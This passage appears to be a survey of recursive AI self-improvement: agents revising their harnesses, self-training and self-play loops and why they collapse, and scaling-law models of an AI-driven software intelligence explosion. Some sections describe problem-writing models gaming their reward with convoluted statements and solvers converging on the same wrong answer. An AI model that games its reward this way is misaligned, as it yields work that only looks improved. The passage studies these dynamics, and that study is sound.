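A separate level for revising the improvement procedure may be useful simply because agents rarely revise it on their own. Turing Post describes an analysis of 1,338 attempts by AI agents to train other language models. The agents completed 5,111 training runs, about four per attempt, and raised average benchmark scores from 10.4% to 23.0%. They prepared data, fixed errors and adjusted settings, but tried a different training strategy in only about 2% of cases.

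The researchers tried several remedies. Adding memory, skills and feedback raised the average score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 41.4% to 62.8%, but the agents still kept to their first strategy. Human advice changed their initial strategy, but they then returned to small adjustments. Giving the agents two to eight times as much computation helped on easier tasks but made almost no difference on the hardest.

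These agents had a good signal about settings but practically none about strategies, the higher level. An agent that tries only one strategy has nothing to compare it with, so feedback at a higher level can be missing even when the evaluator is accurate and the differences between strategies are large.

### Adding layers until the gains stop

Most of these systems have two levels, and MetaRSI has three. Meta^n, which Zae Myung Kim, Young-Jun Lee, Seungyeon Jwa and Dongyeop Kang introduced in August 2026, has no fixed number of layers. Envisioning's *Meta^n (Recursive Self-Improvement through Emergent Depth)* (2026) describes a fixed operation that reads the code of a problem-solving agent and the records of its attempts. The operation then writes a new layer, consisting of a strategy for approaching problems and a library of helper functions. Next, it reads the code and records of the enlarged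 system and writes another layer on top, continuing until new layers no longer improve the score on validation problems.

Each layer affects how the layers below it solve problems, so the layers resemble levels. But the same operation writes every layer, and no layer improves that operation, so adding a layer is also much like running another round. The procedure stays stable because the system never edits the code that does the editing. The design also saves computation, because the system can judge the newest layer by a score for the whole stack instead of running a complete new search for every layer below. However, each attempt takes longer as layers accumulate.

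Meta^n outperformed earlier self-improving agents on eight families of benchmarks, with two language models. It was the only self-improving agent in the comparison to score above zero on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles designed so that memorised skills are of little use. Removing parts of the system showed that most of the benefit of recursion came from the information each layer passed to the next. The layers also took on different roles, such as choosing a strategy or maintaining the library, without being instructed to.

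The search stops when another layer fails to produce a measurable improvement, so the signal has not stayed the same size at every depth. However, the final number of layers depends partly on noise. If further layers made no difference and each version of the system got a score with independent random error, the first useless layer would still have a one in two chance of appearing to help. The chance that two in a row appeared to help would be one in six, and on average the system would add about 0.7 useless layers before stopping. Meta^n searches over many possible stacks, which gives it more chances to find one that scores well by chance. Noise could also end the search too early if an unlucky score hid a small improvement. A deep stack therefore shows that the search kept finding higher scores, but the contribution of each layer has to be tested on new problems.

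### The same budget for plain sampling

All of these systems make many attempts, which can raise performance even if the agent doesn't improve. If an agent solves a problem 30% of the time, it has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. An improvement procedure that tests five agents may seem to have produced a better agent when it has only had five chances to solve the problem.

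Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared four ways of using five attempts per task:

- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts with the same harness.
- Sequential refinement also keeps the harness, but each attempt can build on the one before.
- Harness evolution revises one harness for all the tasks after each round of attempts.
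- Harness scaling revises the harness separately for each task.

The agents attempted the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 by typing commands into a computer. The table gives average success rates for three language models. In the last column, the agent learned from tests whether it had solved the task, and a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts succeeded.

| Method | Without tests | With tests |
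|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Without tests, harness evolution did slightly worse than a single attempt with the original harness. The agent had to judge for itself whether a revision was an improvement, and for one of the three models the success rate fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. With tests, harness evolution gained 11 points, almost entirely because it had five attempts. With only one attempt per task, the evolved harness solved 69.7%, 2 points more than the original.

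This comparison is somewhat unfair to harness evolution, because a better harness could also help with future tasks, while extra attempts help only with the present one. A good enough harness could justify a long search if it were used on thousands of later tasks. To test for this benefit, Wang and colleagues evolved harnesses on 45 of the tasks, used ten more to choose the best, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average success rate on those 34 was 63.2% with either the original or the evolved harness, so evolution produced no average gain on new tasks.

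The results on ARC-AGI-3 were very different. Wang and colleagues compared sequential refinement with harness scaling on all 25 public games, limiting both to 2,000 actions. They started from a well-designed harness, and the first column shows the results when its memory and tools stayed fixed. The score depends on how many levels the agent completed and how few actions it needed compared with a human.

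| Language model | Fixed harness | Agent can revise its memory | Agent can revise the whole harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 25.9 | 38.2 |

The agents wrote tools that compared successive images or tracked routes through a game. In one game, revising the whole harness raised GPT-5.6 Terra's score from 11.8 to 100. On five longer games and simulations, with 12-hour runs, the advantage was smaller, at 13% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 8.5% for GPT-5.4.

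Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks. Terminal-Bench needs little more than a command line, and the agents already solved most of it, so the remaining failures may have been due to the language model. The games left much more room for improvement, gave detailed feedback and required unfamiliar methods. However, the agents adapted their harness to each game separately, so these results don't show that the agents became better at learning new games.

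The experiments also tested only one level of improvement, since nothing revised the procedure for revising the harness. They are a reason for caution about the gains from self-improvement in general, but they don't directly contradict the results for higher levels. In the hyperagent experiments, the fixed and self-modifying improvers had the same number of iterations, and the final agents were tested on separate tasks, so extra attempts alone cannot explain the difference in results. The improvers may still have used different amounts of compute, because a more elaborate agent can make several times as many calls to the language model in each iteration.

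The results for games may also be short-lived. Wang and colleagues deliberately chose models that could make progress on ARC-AGI-3 without saturating it. With the newer Claude Opus 5.0, the harness they started from had already achieved perfect scores on all 25 games without any revision, so researchers could no longer use those games to compare ways of revising a harness with that model.

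## Models trained on their own outputs

Self-training changes the language model's weights, not just its harness. The model writes several answers to each problem, an evaluator scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The improved model then repeats the process. Self-training doesn't add another learner above the model, so "level" here means the ability the model has already reached, and the question is whether the training signal weakens as that ability grows.

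The scores are essential. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, consider a model Q whose successor R learns only to imitate Q's outputs. The successor's expected error is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R),

where H(Q) is the randomness of Q's own outputs and D(Q‖R) measures how much R differs from Q. Only D depends on R, and it is smallest when R equals Q. Perfect self-imitation therefore gives back the same model, and any improvement has to come from the scoring.

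### Why success weakens a pass-or-fail signal

Many systems score an answer 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If the model passes with probability p, the variance of the score is p(1 − p). The variance falls from 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% to 0.0475 at 95%.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the pass rate p depends on a single number θ, the model's skill, through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The gradient of p with respect to θ is then the same expression, p(1 − p), so it is about a fifth as large at a 95% pass rate as at 50%.

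A popular training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with other answers to the same problem. It adjusts the model in proportion to

(score − mean score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If four of eight answers are right, the right ones get +1 and the wrong ones get −1. If seven are right, they get +0.38 each and the wrong one gets −2.65. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every answer gets 0 and the group provides no training signal. If each answer is independently right with probability p, the probability of this is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

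| Pass rate | Variance | Groups of eight that teach nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 80% | 0.16 | 17% |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 66% |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 92% |

Dividing by the standard deviation partly makes up for the smaller variance. In a group with seven right answers out of eight, the absolute values of the adjustments add up to two thirds of the total in an evenly split group. But mixed groups become rarer as the pass rate approaches 100%. With 64 answers per problem, only 4% of groups would be unanimous at a pass rate of 95%, but this takes eight times as much computation as using eight answers.

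Problems that are too hard cause the same trouble, since a pass rate of 5% gives the same figures as 95%. An average pass rate can also hide this. If the model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half, its average is 50%, but no group contains both correct and incorrect answers.

Harder tasks can restore the signal. In the simple model, let a task of difficulty d have the pass rate 1/(1 + e^(d − θ)). Starting from θ = 0, plain gradient steps with a step size of 0.01 take about this many updates:

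| Pass rate reached on the original tasks (d = 0) | Training on the original tasks | Training on tasks kept at a 50% pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2,500 | 1,200 |
| 99% | 10,800 | 1,800 |
| 99.9% | 101,000 | 2,800 |

On the original tasks, cutting the failure rate tenfold eventually takes about ten times as many updates. With harder tasks, each tenfold cut takes roughly another 900 updates, assuming that everything learned on hard tasks also helps on easy ones and that somebody can supply harder tasks and score them correctly.

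### When the model judges its own answers

Without an answer key, a model can judge its own answers, which works if it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of the answers the model keeps after filtering, minus the accuracy of all its answers.

Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, and the model keeps 54 of those and 24 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 78 answers it keeps, 54 are right, so accuracy rises from 60% to 69% and the gap is 9 points. If the model kept right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero.

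Song and colleagues ran several rounds of self-training on school mathematics problems, using models with 7 to 72 billion weights. The gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size, so larger models did not keep improving for more rounds. With some judging methods, however, models originally trained with more computation could remove a larger share of their errors in one round.

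The definition helps to explain why the gap closes so quickly. If a judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer, and training makes the model reproduce exactly the answers the judge accepted, the gap is zero after one round, because filtering the model's new answers would remove nothing. In the example, accuracy would stay at 69%, and every remaining error would be one that the judge misses. Real judges are less consistent, and this judge changes along with the model, which may be why some gap remains in a second or third round.

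Some tasks have almost no gap from the start. On factual questions it was below one percentage point, probably because checking a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. Small sudoku puzzles are in principle much easier to check than to solve, but only the largest models benefited from filtering. It raised the accuracy of one model with 72 billion weights from 9% to 26%.

Song and colleagues also measured how often at least one of k answers was right. Over the rounds, this rate rose for small k but fell for large k, so the model was losing correct answers that it had previously produced only occasionally. This leaves later rounds less to learn from, because an evaluator can only reward answers that the model writes.

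### Systems that write their own tasks

A model can also write new problems as it improves. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one language model, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each problem ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label, the answer that training treats as correct. If a share p̂ of the answers agree with the label, the Challenger's reward is

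1 − 2|p̂ − ½|,

minus a penalty for problems that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. The Solver then trains on problems where between three and seven of the ten answers match the label.

The table gives the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks for a model with 4 billion weights. Huang and colleagues also tried a version in which one model played both roles. They used Google's Gemini to estimate how many labels were correct.

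| Round | Score, two models | Correct labels | Score, one model | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 42.6 | | 42.6 | |
| 1 | 48.1 | 71% | 47.3 | 63% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56% | 47.0 | 47% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 49% | 45.6 | 33% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42% | 43.9 | 34% |

With two models, the first round produced 84% of the total gain, and the fourth undid more than a third of it. A separate check of the first three rounds with GPT-4o gave higher label accuracies (79%, 69% and 63%), but they also fell each round.

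The 50% target refers to agreement among the Solver's answers, not their correctness. The Challenger can therefore keep the variance of the scores near its maximum, and the signal large, while the scores become less accurate. Averaging more answers doesn't help if the most common answer is wrong.

Wrong labels are probably only part of the explanation. A model with 0.6 billion weights peaked after the first round, when 71% of its labels were correct, while the larger model was still improving in the third round, when 49% of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on generated data also reduces the variety of a model's answers.

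In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this by running R-Zero for 15 rounds. They gave the Solver eight attempts at each of 500 problems it had not trained on.

| Round | Average pass rate | At least one of eight correct | Distinct correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 (peak) | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
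| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

By round 15, the model could no longer solve many problems it could solve at round 4, even with eight attempts. Six self-training methods all showed the same rise, plateau and decline over 15 rounds.

Wang and colleagues also found an early warning that accuracy is about to peak. They trained a small language model on one round's questions and answers, then measured how much worse it predicted the next round's. When the difference is near zero, the new round contains little that the previous one did not. In the R-Zero run, this happened at round 3, one round before the peak. In all six methods, the difference fell below a tenth of its first value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two such rounds in a row gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% without early stopping. This was within one percentage point of the accuracy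 from stopping at the best possible time.

This measures novelty, not correctness, since nonsense is also hard to predict. It can detect when a system is repeating itself, but it could miss one that keeps making new mistakes.

*R-Diverse* (2026) reports that new questions often require the same reasoning as earlier ones but are worded differently, which can make repetition hard to see. A penalty that compares questions only within a batch also allows the generator to return to old ones later. R-Diverse addresses both problems and scored higher than R-Zero in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, but it was one of the six methods that eventually declined.

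Label quality can improve even as the selected problems get harder, as it did over three rounds in *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026). That system selects from an existing pool of unlabelled problems instead of writing its own, so it is less likely to train on badly posed questions. Three rounds are too few to rule out a later decline, because R-Zero was also still improving at that point.

### Outside verification

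In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model writes programming tasks and solves them. The system checks them by running the code instead of taking a majority vote, so correctness doesn't depend on which answer the model gives most often.

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) switched two uses of this check on and off separately. Their model writes a short Python program and then predicts its output. Running the program can show whether the prediction is right, and whether the task is usable, meaning that the program runs and gives the same output twice. The researchers repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language where every program has exactly one output. The ranges in the table cover different ways of rewarding the model for writing tasks.

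| Predictions scored by | Unusable tasks removed | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Running the code | Yes | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Agreement among predictions | Yes | 0.67 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Running the code | No | 0.002–0.006 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Agreement among predictions | No | 0.002–0.007 | 0.18–0.38 |

Removing unusable tasks mattered far more than scoring the predictions correctly. Without this filter, the training set filled with Python programs whose output could change from one run to the next, and the model could learn little from them even with a correct scoring rule. When the model was scored on how well its answers agreed with each other, it learned to give the same wrong answer every time. The agreement score rose nearly to 1 while accuracy fell nearly to 0. Every group of answers was then unanimous, which left no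 training signal to correct the model.

When the filter admitted 5% of the unusable tasks, the difference between agreement and accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, though accuracy on separate test problems held up. Accuracy on output prediction collapsed when the filter admitted 40%. A system that monitors only its test score could therefore miss the early damage from unusable tasks.

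Training can be unstable even when the tasks are sound and the scores are correct. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight model on a fixed set of programming problems and used tests to score each answer. The pass rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 updates, then fell nearly to zero by update 200. This was a single run, but shorter runs in sequence showed the same rise and fall with several random seeds and two model sizes.

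Fading variance cannot explain this collapse, because the variance at a pass rate of 81% is still 0.15. Lin attributes it to excessive optimization, which narrowed the model's behaviour around patterns that had earned rewards and overwrote more general programming skills. Replacing the basic reinforcement learning method used in the original runs with GRPO raised the average pass rate at the end of a sequence from 11.8% to 20.7%, but each run of 20 updates still ended about 17 points below its peak. With the basic method, returning to the best version and stopping the next run earlier gave 22.2%, so much of the loss was avoidable without better feedback.

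A task can also help preserve more basic features of language. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained two models on their own text for ten generations in English, German and Turkish. They measured compositionality, the regular use of parts to build the meaning of a whole. When they kept all the text, compositionality rose at first and then fell. Filtering the text by its usefulness for a task prevented the fall, but random filtering did not.

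### How much outside correction is enough

Outside correction can become a smaller part of each round without losing its effect. Zenil and colleagues represent a model by the probabilities it gives to possible outputs, and let each round mix in a share α_t of a fixed outside distribution P:

Q_{t+1} = α_t·P + (1 − α_t)·Q_t.

Each round multiplies the difference between the model and P by 1 − α_t. After t rounds, the remaining fraction of the original difference is

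β_t = (1 − α_0)(1 − α_1)…(1 − α_{t−1}).

If every share is below 1, this product tends to zero exactly when the shares sum to infinity. The product can therefore tend to zero even if the shares do too, as long as they shrink slowly enough.

| Outside share in round t (from t = 0) | Sum of all shares | Difference left after 10 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% every round | infinite | 60% | practically 0% |
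| 1/(t + 2) | infinite | 9% | 0.1% |
| 1/(t + 2)² | 0.64 | 55% | 50% |

In the last row, half of the original difference remains forever, although every round includes some outside correction.

This calculation ignores sampling. If each new model copies the frequencies in N outputs from the previous one, each generation loses on average a fraction 1/N of the diversity (the chance that two random outputs differ). Rare outputs disappear by chance and cannot return without outside data. Zenil and colleagues show that the error still tends to zero if the sample size N_t also grows fast enough that N_t·α_t increases without limit.

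For example, the outside share in round t could be 1/(t + 2) and the sample size (t + 2)². In round 100, the outside share is only about 1%, but the sample has about 10,400 outputs. If the share is the fraction of the sample that comes from outside, about 102 of these outputs do, compared with two in round 0. Under these conditions, the proportion of outside data can shrink, but the amount has to keep growing.

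The result assumes that P never changes, that there are finitely many possible outputs, and that each update produces exactly the stated mixture. Neural network training satisfies none of these assumptions exactly. The sampling condition is sufficient but may be stricter than necessary. Most importantly, the theorem shows that the model converges to P, so it gives no way of surpassing that reference. A proof checker can support improvement beyond existing examples because it can reject a wrong proof of a theorem nobody has proved before. The checker's influence doesn't correspond to any particular share of the training data.

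### A supply of harder tasks

Verification keeps the scores accurate, and early stopping prevents a later decline. Both work with a fixed set of tasks, but neither stops the training signal from fading as the model masters those tasks. Sampling larger groups of answers only delays the fading. Keeping the pass rate near 50% requires harder tasks as the model improves.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, learned by playing against itself. Against an equally strong opponent, a player wins half of the decisive games however strong both become, so the outcome remains uncertain. The rules also decide every game correctly. Zenil and colleagues point out that the rules therefore keep the program's feedback independent of its own judgment, even though it generates all its own games.

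Draws can still weaken the signal, even between equal opponents. If a draw counts as half a win and a share d of games are drawn, the variance of the result is (1 − d)/4. With 90% draws it is 0.025, lower than for a pass-or-fail task with a 95% pass rate. In a game that ends in a draw under perfect play, the signal therefore disappears as the players approach perfect play.

Outside games, a model that writes problems takes the opponent's place, and rewarding it for difficulty can encourage it to write harder ones. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains agents to search for information, the writer earns less for simple questions as the solver improves, so it moves toward questions that require more steps. The information for these questions comes from the external search environment.

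However, difficulty alone is a poor target. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights on 3,323 mathematics problems for 200 rounds. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, scored every attempt. For each unsolved problem, a second model wrote a related but simpler one. The second model's reward depended on whether its problem was hard but solvable, and on how a third model, the Guide, rated the problem's relevance and clarity.

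Without the Guide, the writer produced more solvable problems, but they helped the solver less. Over 80% of them had conclusions that joined several statements with "or", compared with under 10% of the original problems. The solver could learn to prove these convoluted statements without getting better at the mathematics that mattered. When the writer was also not given the unsolved problems, the system did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original set.

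Keeping the writer fixed avoided this kind of degeneration, but the training signal still faded. The solver soon mastered the types of problem the writer produced, and the number of useful new ones fell. The solver's training method also mattered. One popular method made its answers nearly identical across attempts, so it solved each problem either always or never. The writer earned no reward in either case, so it stopped learning too.

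The full system avoided these failures. Its solver trained on correct proofs of problems that it solved no more than half the time, and it kept improving throughout the run. It eventually solved more of the problems than a model with 671 billion weights did with four attempts at each. Bailey and colleagues project that it would ultimately solve 67.1% of them, versus 65.5% without the Guide. This difference is only slightly larger than the projections' uncertainty of about 1.1 points, but the full system was ahead throughout training.

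This is good evidence that self-training can last far longer than the few rounds in R-Zero. But the system had a perfect checker and a fixed set of hard target problems, both chosen by people, and its Guide stayed fixed during training. Bailey and colleagues expect that the hardest problems would require a Guide that learns which intermediate problems are useful, so part of the evaluator would then be trained in the same loop.

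Another option is to add more outside information. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that self-play lasts only if each round contains more that the model can learn. They recommend letting the writer and solver improve in turn, bringing in new sources of tasks, and enlarging the model and its computing budget so that it can learn from those tasks. Wang and colleagues tested outside data after their early-warning measure had stopped a run. They added problems that resembled the model's failures but differed from its earlier training data, which raised its average mathematics score from 53.6 to 55.7. Once the model had mastered these problems, it would need more unfamiliar ones to keep learning.

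## Scaling laws and AI research as an improvement loop

Enlarging a model and its computing budget is the most dependable known way to improve it, and researchers have measured the returns closely. They fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results of training runs of different sizes. For pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text, the usual form is

L(C) = L_∞ + k·C^(−α).

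L is the loss, a measure of prediction error, and C is the compute, or amount of computation. L_∞ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, since no model can predict text perfectly. The rest of L is the reducible loss, and the exponent α determines how fast it falls as compute grows.

### What a constant exponent shows

*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of α as low as 0.05. At that value, each doubling of compute removes 3.4% of the reducible loss, so halving that loss takes 20 doublings, or about a million times as much compute.

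| Compute | Reducible loss | Removed by the next doubling | Removed per unit of compute added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.024 | 0.00002 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.017 | 0.00000002 |

When the exponent is constant, each doubling of compute removes the same share of the remaining loss. In absolute terms, a doubling in the last row removes half as much loss as one in the first row, and a single unit of compute removes about one two-millionth as much.

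Progress has looked steady because spending has grown exponentially. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models grow 4.1-fold a year. With α = 0.05, that growth removes 6.8% of the reducible loss each year and halves it in about ten years. If budgets instead grew each year by a fixed amount equal to the first year's budget, ten years of growth would remove only 11% of the reducible loss.

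A better algorithm has the same effect as more compute. If it reaches a given loss with 1/1.4 of the compute, switching to it lowers the reducible loss by 1.7% with the same compute. A speedup of 1.1 lowers it by 0.5%. The training signal at level 1 is therefore small when measured in loss, even if the saving is worth millions of dollars. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2% change in loss can shift the estimated compute by 40%, so one badly chosen setting can hide a real speedup or make one appear where there is none.

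### Optimizers at larger scales

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten optimizers with AdamW, the version of Adam that has long been standard in pretraining. They used language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights and tuned each optimizer's settings separately. The fastest optimizers, including Muon and SOAP, treat a layer's weights as a matrix instead of adjusting each weight individually. Their speedup over AdamW fell from about 1.4 times for the smallest models to 1.1 times for the largest.

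Many earlier papers had claimed that a new optimizer doubled training speed. Wen and colleagues found that tuning only the step size in a widely copied AdamW recipe could also make a small model train twice as fast, so some of the new optimizers had probably beaten a poorly tuned baseline.

If the speedup kept shrinking, a better optimizer would barely help the largest models. Qiu and colleagues dispute the trend. They trained models of 0.19 to 1.4 billion weights and found a speedup near 1.4 throughout, as long as they scaled the step size and weight decay correctly with model size. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that works for AdamW, the speedup at 1.4 billion weights dropped below 1.1. Wen and colleagues had extrapolated the settings of their largest models from smaller ones, so their result may partly reflect poor settings. Their figure of 1.1 also comes from models trained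 on eight times the usual amount of data, which could also have affected the speedup.

Other comparisons are mixed. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Muon got worse as models grew, but a variant called D-Muon was consistent at every size. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Muon and SOAP still beat AdamW on models with up to 72 billion weights. The experiment used batches of up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per update, and AdamW performs poorly with batches that large. The results therefore show that the advantage can persist in larger models, but not that it stays at 1.4.

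I would be wrong to call the optimizer signal constant on this evidence, or to call it fading.

The speedup depends on how well researchers carry settings over from small models to large ones, because tuning the largest models directly takes too much compute. Small-scale trials therefore give a biased estimate of the best settings for large models, just as short trials give a biased estimate of the best step size for long runs. The low scaling exponent also makes learned optimizers harder to evaluate, since their final loss may differ from Muon's by less than 0.001.

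### Gains that grow with compute

Some improvements become more valuable at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual components from a small Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Removing most components less than doubled the compute needed, and the value of these components did not depend on scale. Together, the improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, an older type of network, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

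Most of the missing progress seems to come from the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, which has a larger scaling exponent. Suppose reducible loss falls with compute C as C^(−0.05) for the old design and C^(−0.06) for the new one. Matching the new design then takes C^0.2 times as much compute with the old one. This factor grows from 4 at C = 1,000 to 16 at C = 1,000,000, even with no further improvement to the new design. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy target loss and 29-fold at a harder one.

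Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate these curves to account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from the Transformer and from a better balance between model size and training data. Their largest Transformer had only 29 million weights, so the extrapolation covers many orders of magnitude and the exact share is uncertain. If they are broadly right, much of the gain came from these two ideas becoming more valuable as training compute increased, rather than from a steady flow of new ideas.

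### Reinforcement learning reaches a ceiling

After pretraining, companies train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score. Here the curve has a different shape. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the pass rate on separate mathematics problems with

R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

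R_0 is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. With B = 1, for example, the model has made 50% of the gain at C_mid, 67% at twice that compute, 80% at four times and 94% at sixteen times.

Near the ceiling, each doubling of compute in this example halves the remaining gap, whereas in pretraining with α = 0.05 it removes 3.4% of the gap. The curve therefore levels off because the gap is nearly closed, not because compute has become ineffective at closing it. The ceiling can still be well below a perfect score.

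Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out which choices affect the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and the formula for the training objective also affected it. Problem order and score normalization mainly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling. Some methods that were ahead early had lower ceilings, so anyone choosing from a short trial would have picked the wrong one.

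For the best recipe, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the next 50,000. This is strong evidence that the ceiling is real for one model and one set of problems. A larger model had a higher ceiling. All the runs repeated the same training problems, so the results do not describe a system that keeps getting new ones.

Most training runs may also stop too early to reach the flat part. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a simpler law, in which each doubling adds a constant amount to the score, fits typical runs about as well. This law cannot hold indefinitely, because a model that starts at a pass rate of 61% and gains 5 percentage points per doubling would exceed 100% after eight doublings.

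### Returns to research effort

The exponents describe what compute achieves with a given method. People find better methods with increasing help from AI, so AI research as a whole can form a loop in which better software speeds up the search for better software.

Economists measure the returns to research effort with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is the capability that a given amount of compute provides. Each further doubling of efficiency multiplies the required cumulative effort by 2^(1/r), which is 1.8 at r = 1.2 and 2.7 at r = 0.7.

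Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that research speed rises in proportion to efficiency. After each doubling, the next one takes more effort but the researchers are twice as fast. Its duration changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

When r = 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before, and when r = 0.7, it takes 35% more. The comparison below assumes the first doubling takes a year.

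| r | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.3 years | 14.5 years | 53 years |
| 1.0 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 7.6 months | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |

At r = 1.2, infinitely many further doublings would take 9.2 years in total. Efficiency cannot become infinite, so r would have to fall at some point, or efficiency would reach a physical limit.

Research gets harder in every row. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) points out that progress can still accelerate over calendar time while comparable improvements take more and more work, because society puts in more resources. The paper's stricter criterion for recursive self-improvement is that each system in a sequence must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work than its predecessor. On fixed hardware, running time measures the computation used, so a loop with r above 1 would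 meet this criterion, but an acceleration that came only from buying more chips would not.

The available estimates of r do not settle whether it is above or below 1. In *Do the returns to software R&D point towards a singularity?* (2024), the research group Epoch AI estimated r for several kinds of software and found values on both sides of 1, with wide margins of error. The research organisation Forethought uses a central value of 1.2 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If r were 0.4, each doubling would take 183% more time than the last, and if it were 3.6, each would take 39% less. If all values in the range are equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the chance that r exceeds 1 is 58%.

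The findings of Gundlach and colleagues give reason to suspect that historical estimates are too high. If efficiency rose partly because growing budgets made the Transformer more valuable, then some of the gains attributed to research effort came from compute, and a loop running on fixed hardware would not get them.

### Compute for experiments

The calculation assumes that research speed keeps up with software efficiency. The main objection is that researchers need experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. If a laboratory had ten times as many AI researchers but no more chips, the researchers would have to wait for results.

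If research speed rises only as efficiency to the power s, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − s) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates only if r·s is above 1. With r = 1.2 and s = 0.7, each doubling takes 10% more time than the last, instead of the 11% less it would take with s = 1. With s = 0.5, r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate.

More efficient software does reduce the compute that some experiments need. If training a model of a given ability takes half as much compute, a laboratory can train twice as many. Researchers can also think harder about which experiments to run, or run smaller ones. But the optimizer comparisons show that small experiments can give misleading results, and the LSTM comparison shows that they can make the best ideas look worse than they are. If a laboratory needs full-scale runs to judge a method, it can't do more of them just because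 its researchers think faster.

### Losses, rising difficulty and delay

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* puts several of these obstacles into one model. It measures capability on a logarithmic scale and defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

R_AI = χ·a / σ.

Here, a is the proportional increase in research productivity that a small gain in capability could bring, χ is the fraction of this increase that reaches the next system after testing, integration and training, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small gain in capability leads to larger gains later if R_AI is above 1, but its effect fades if R_AI is below 1.

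The simpler model is the special case in which research speed is proportional to efficiency and none of the benefit is lost. Then χ·a = 1 and σ = 1/r, so R_AI equals r. If r = 1.2, losing 20% of the benefit reduces R_AI to 0.96 and ends the self-amplification.

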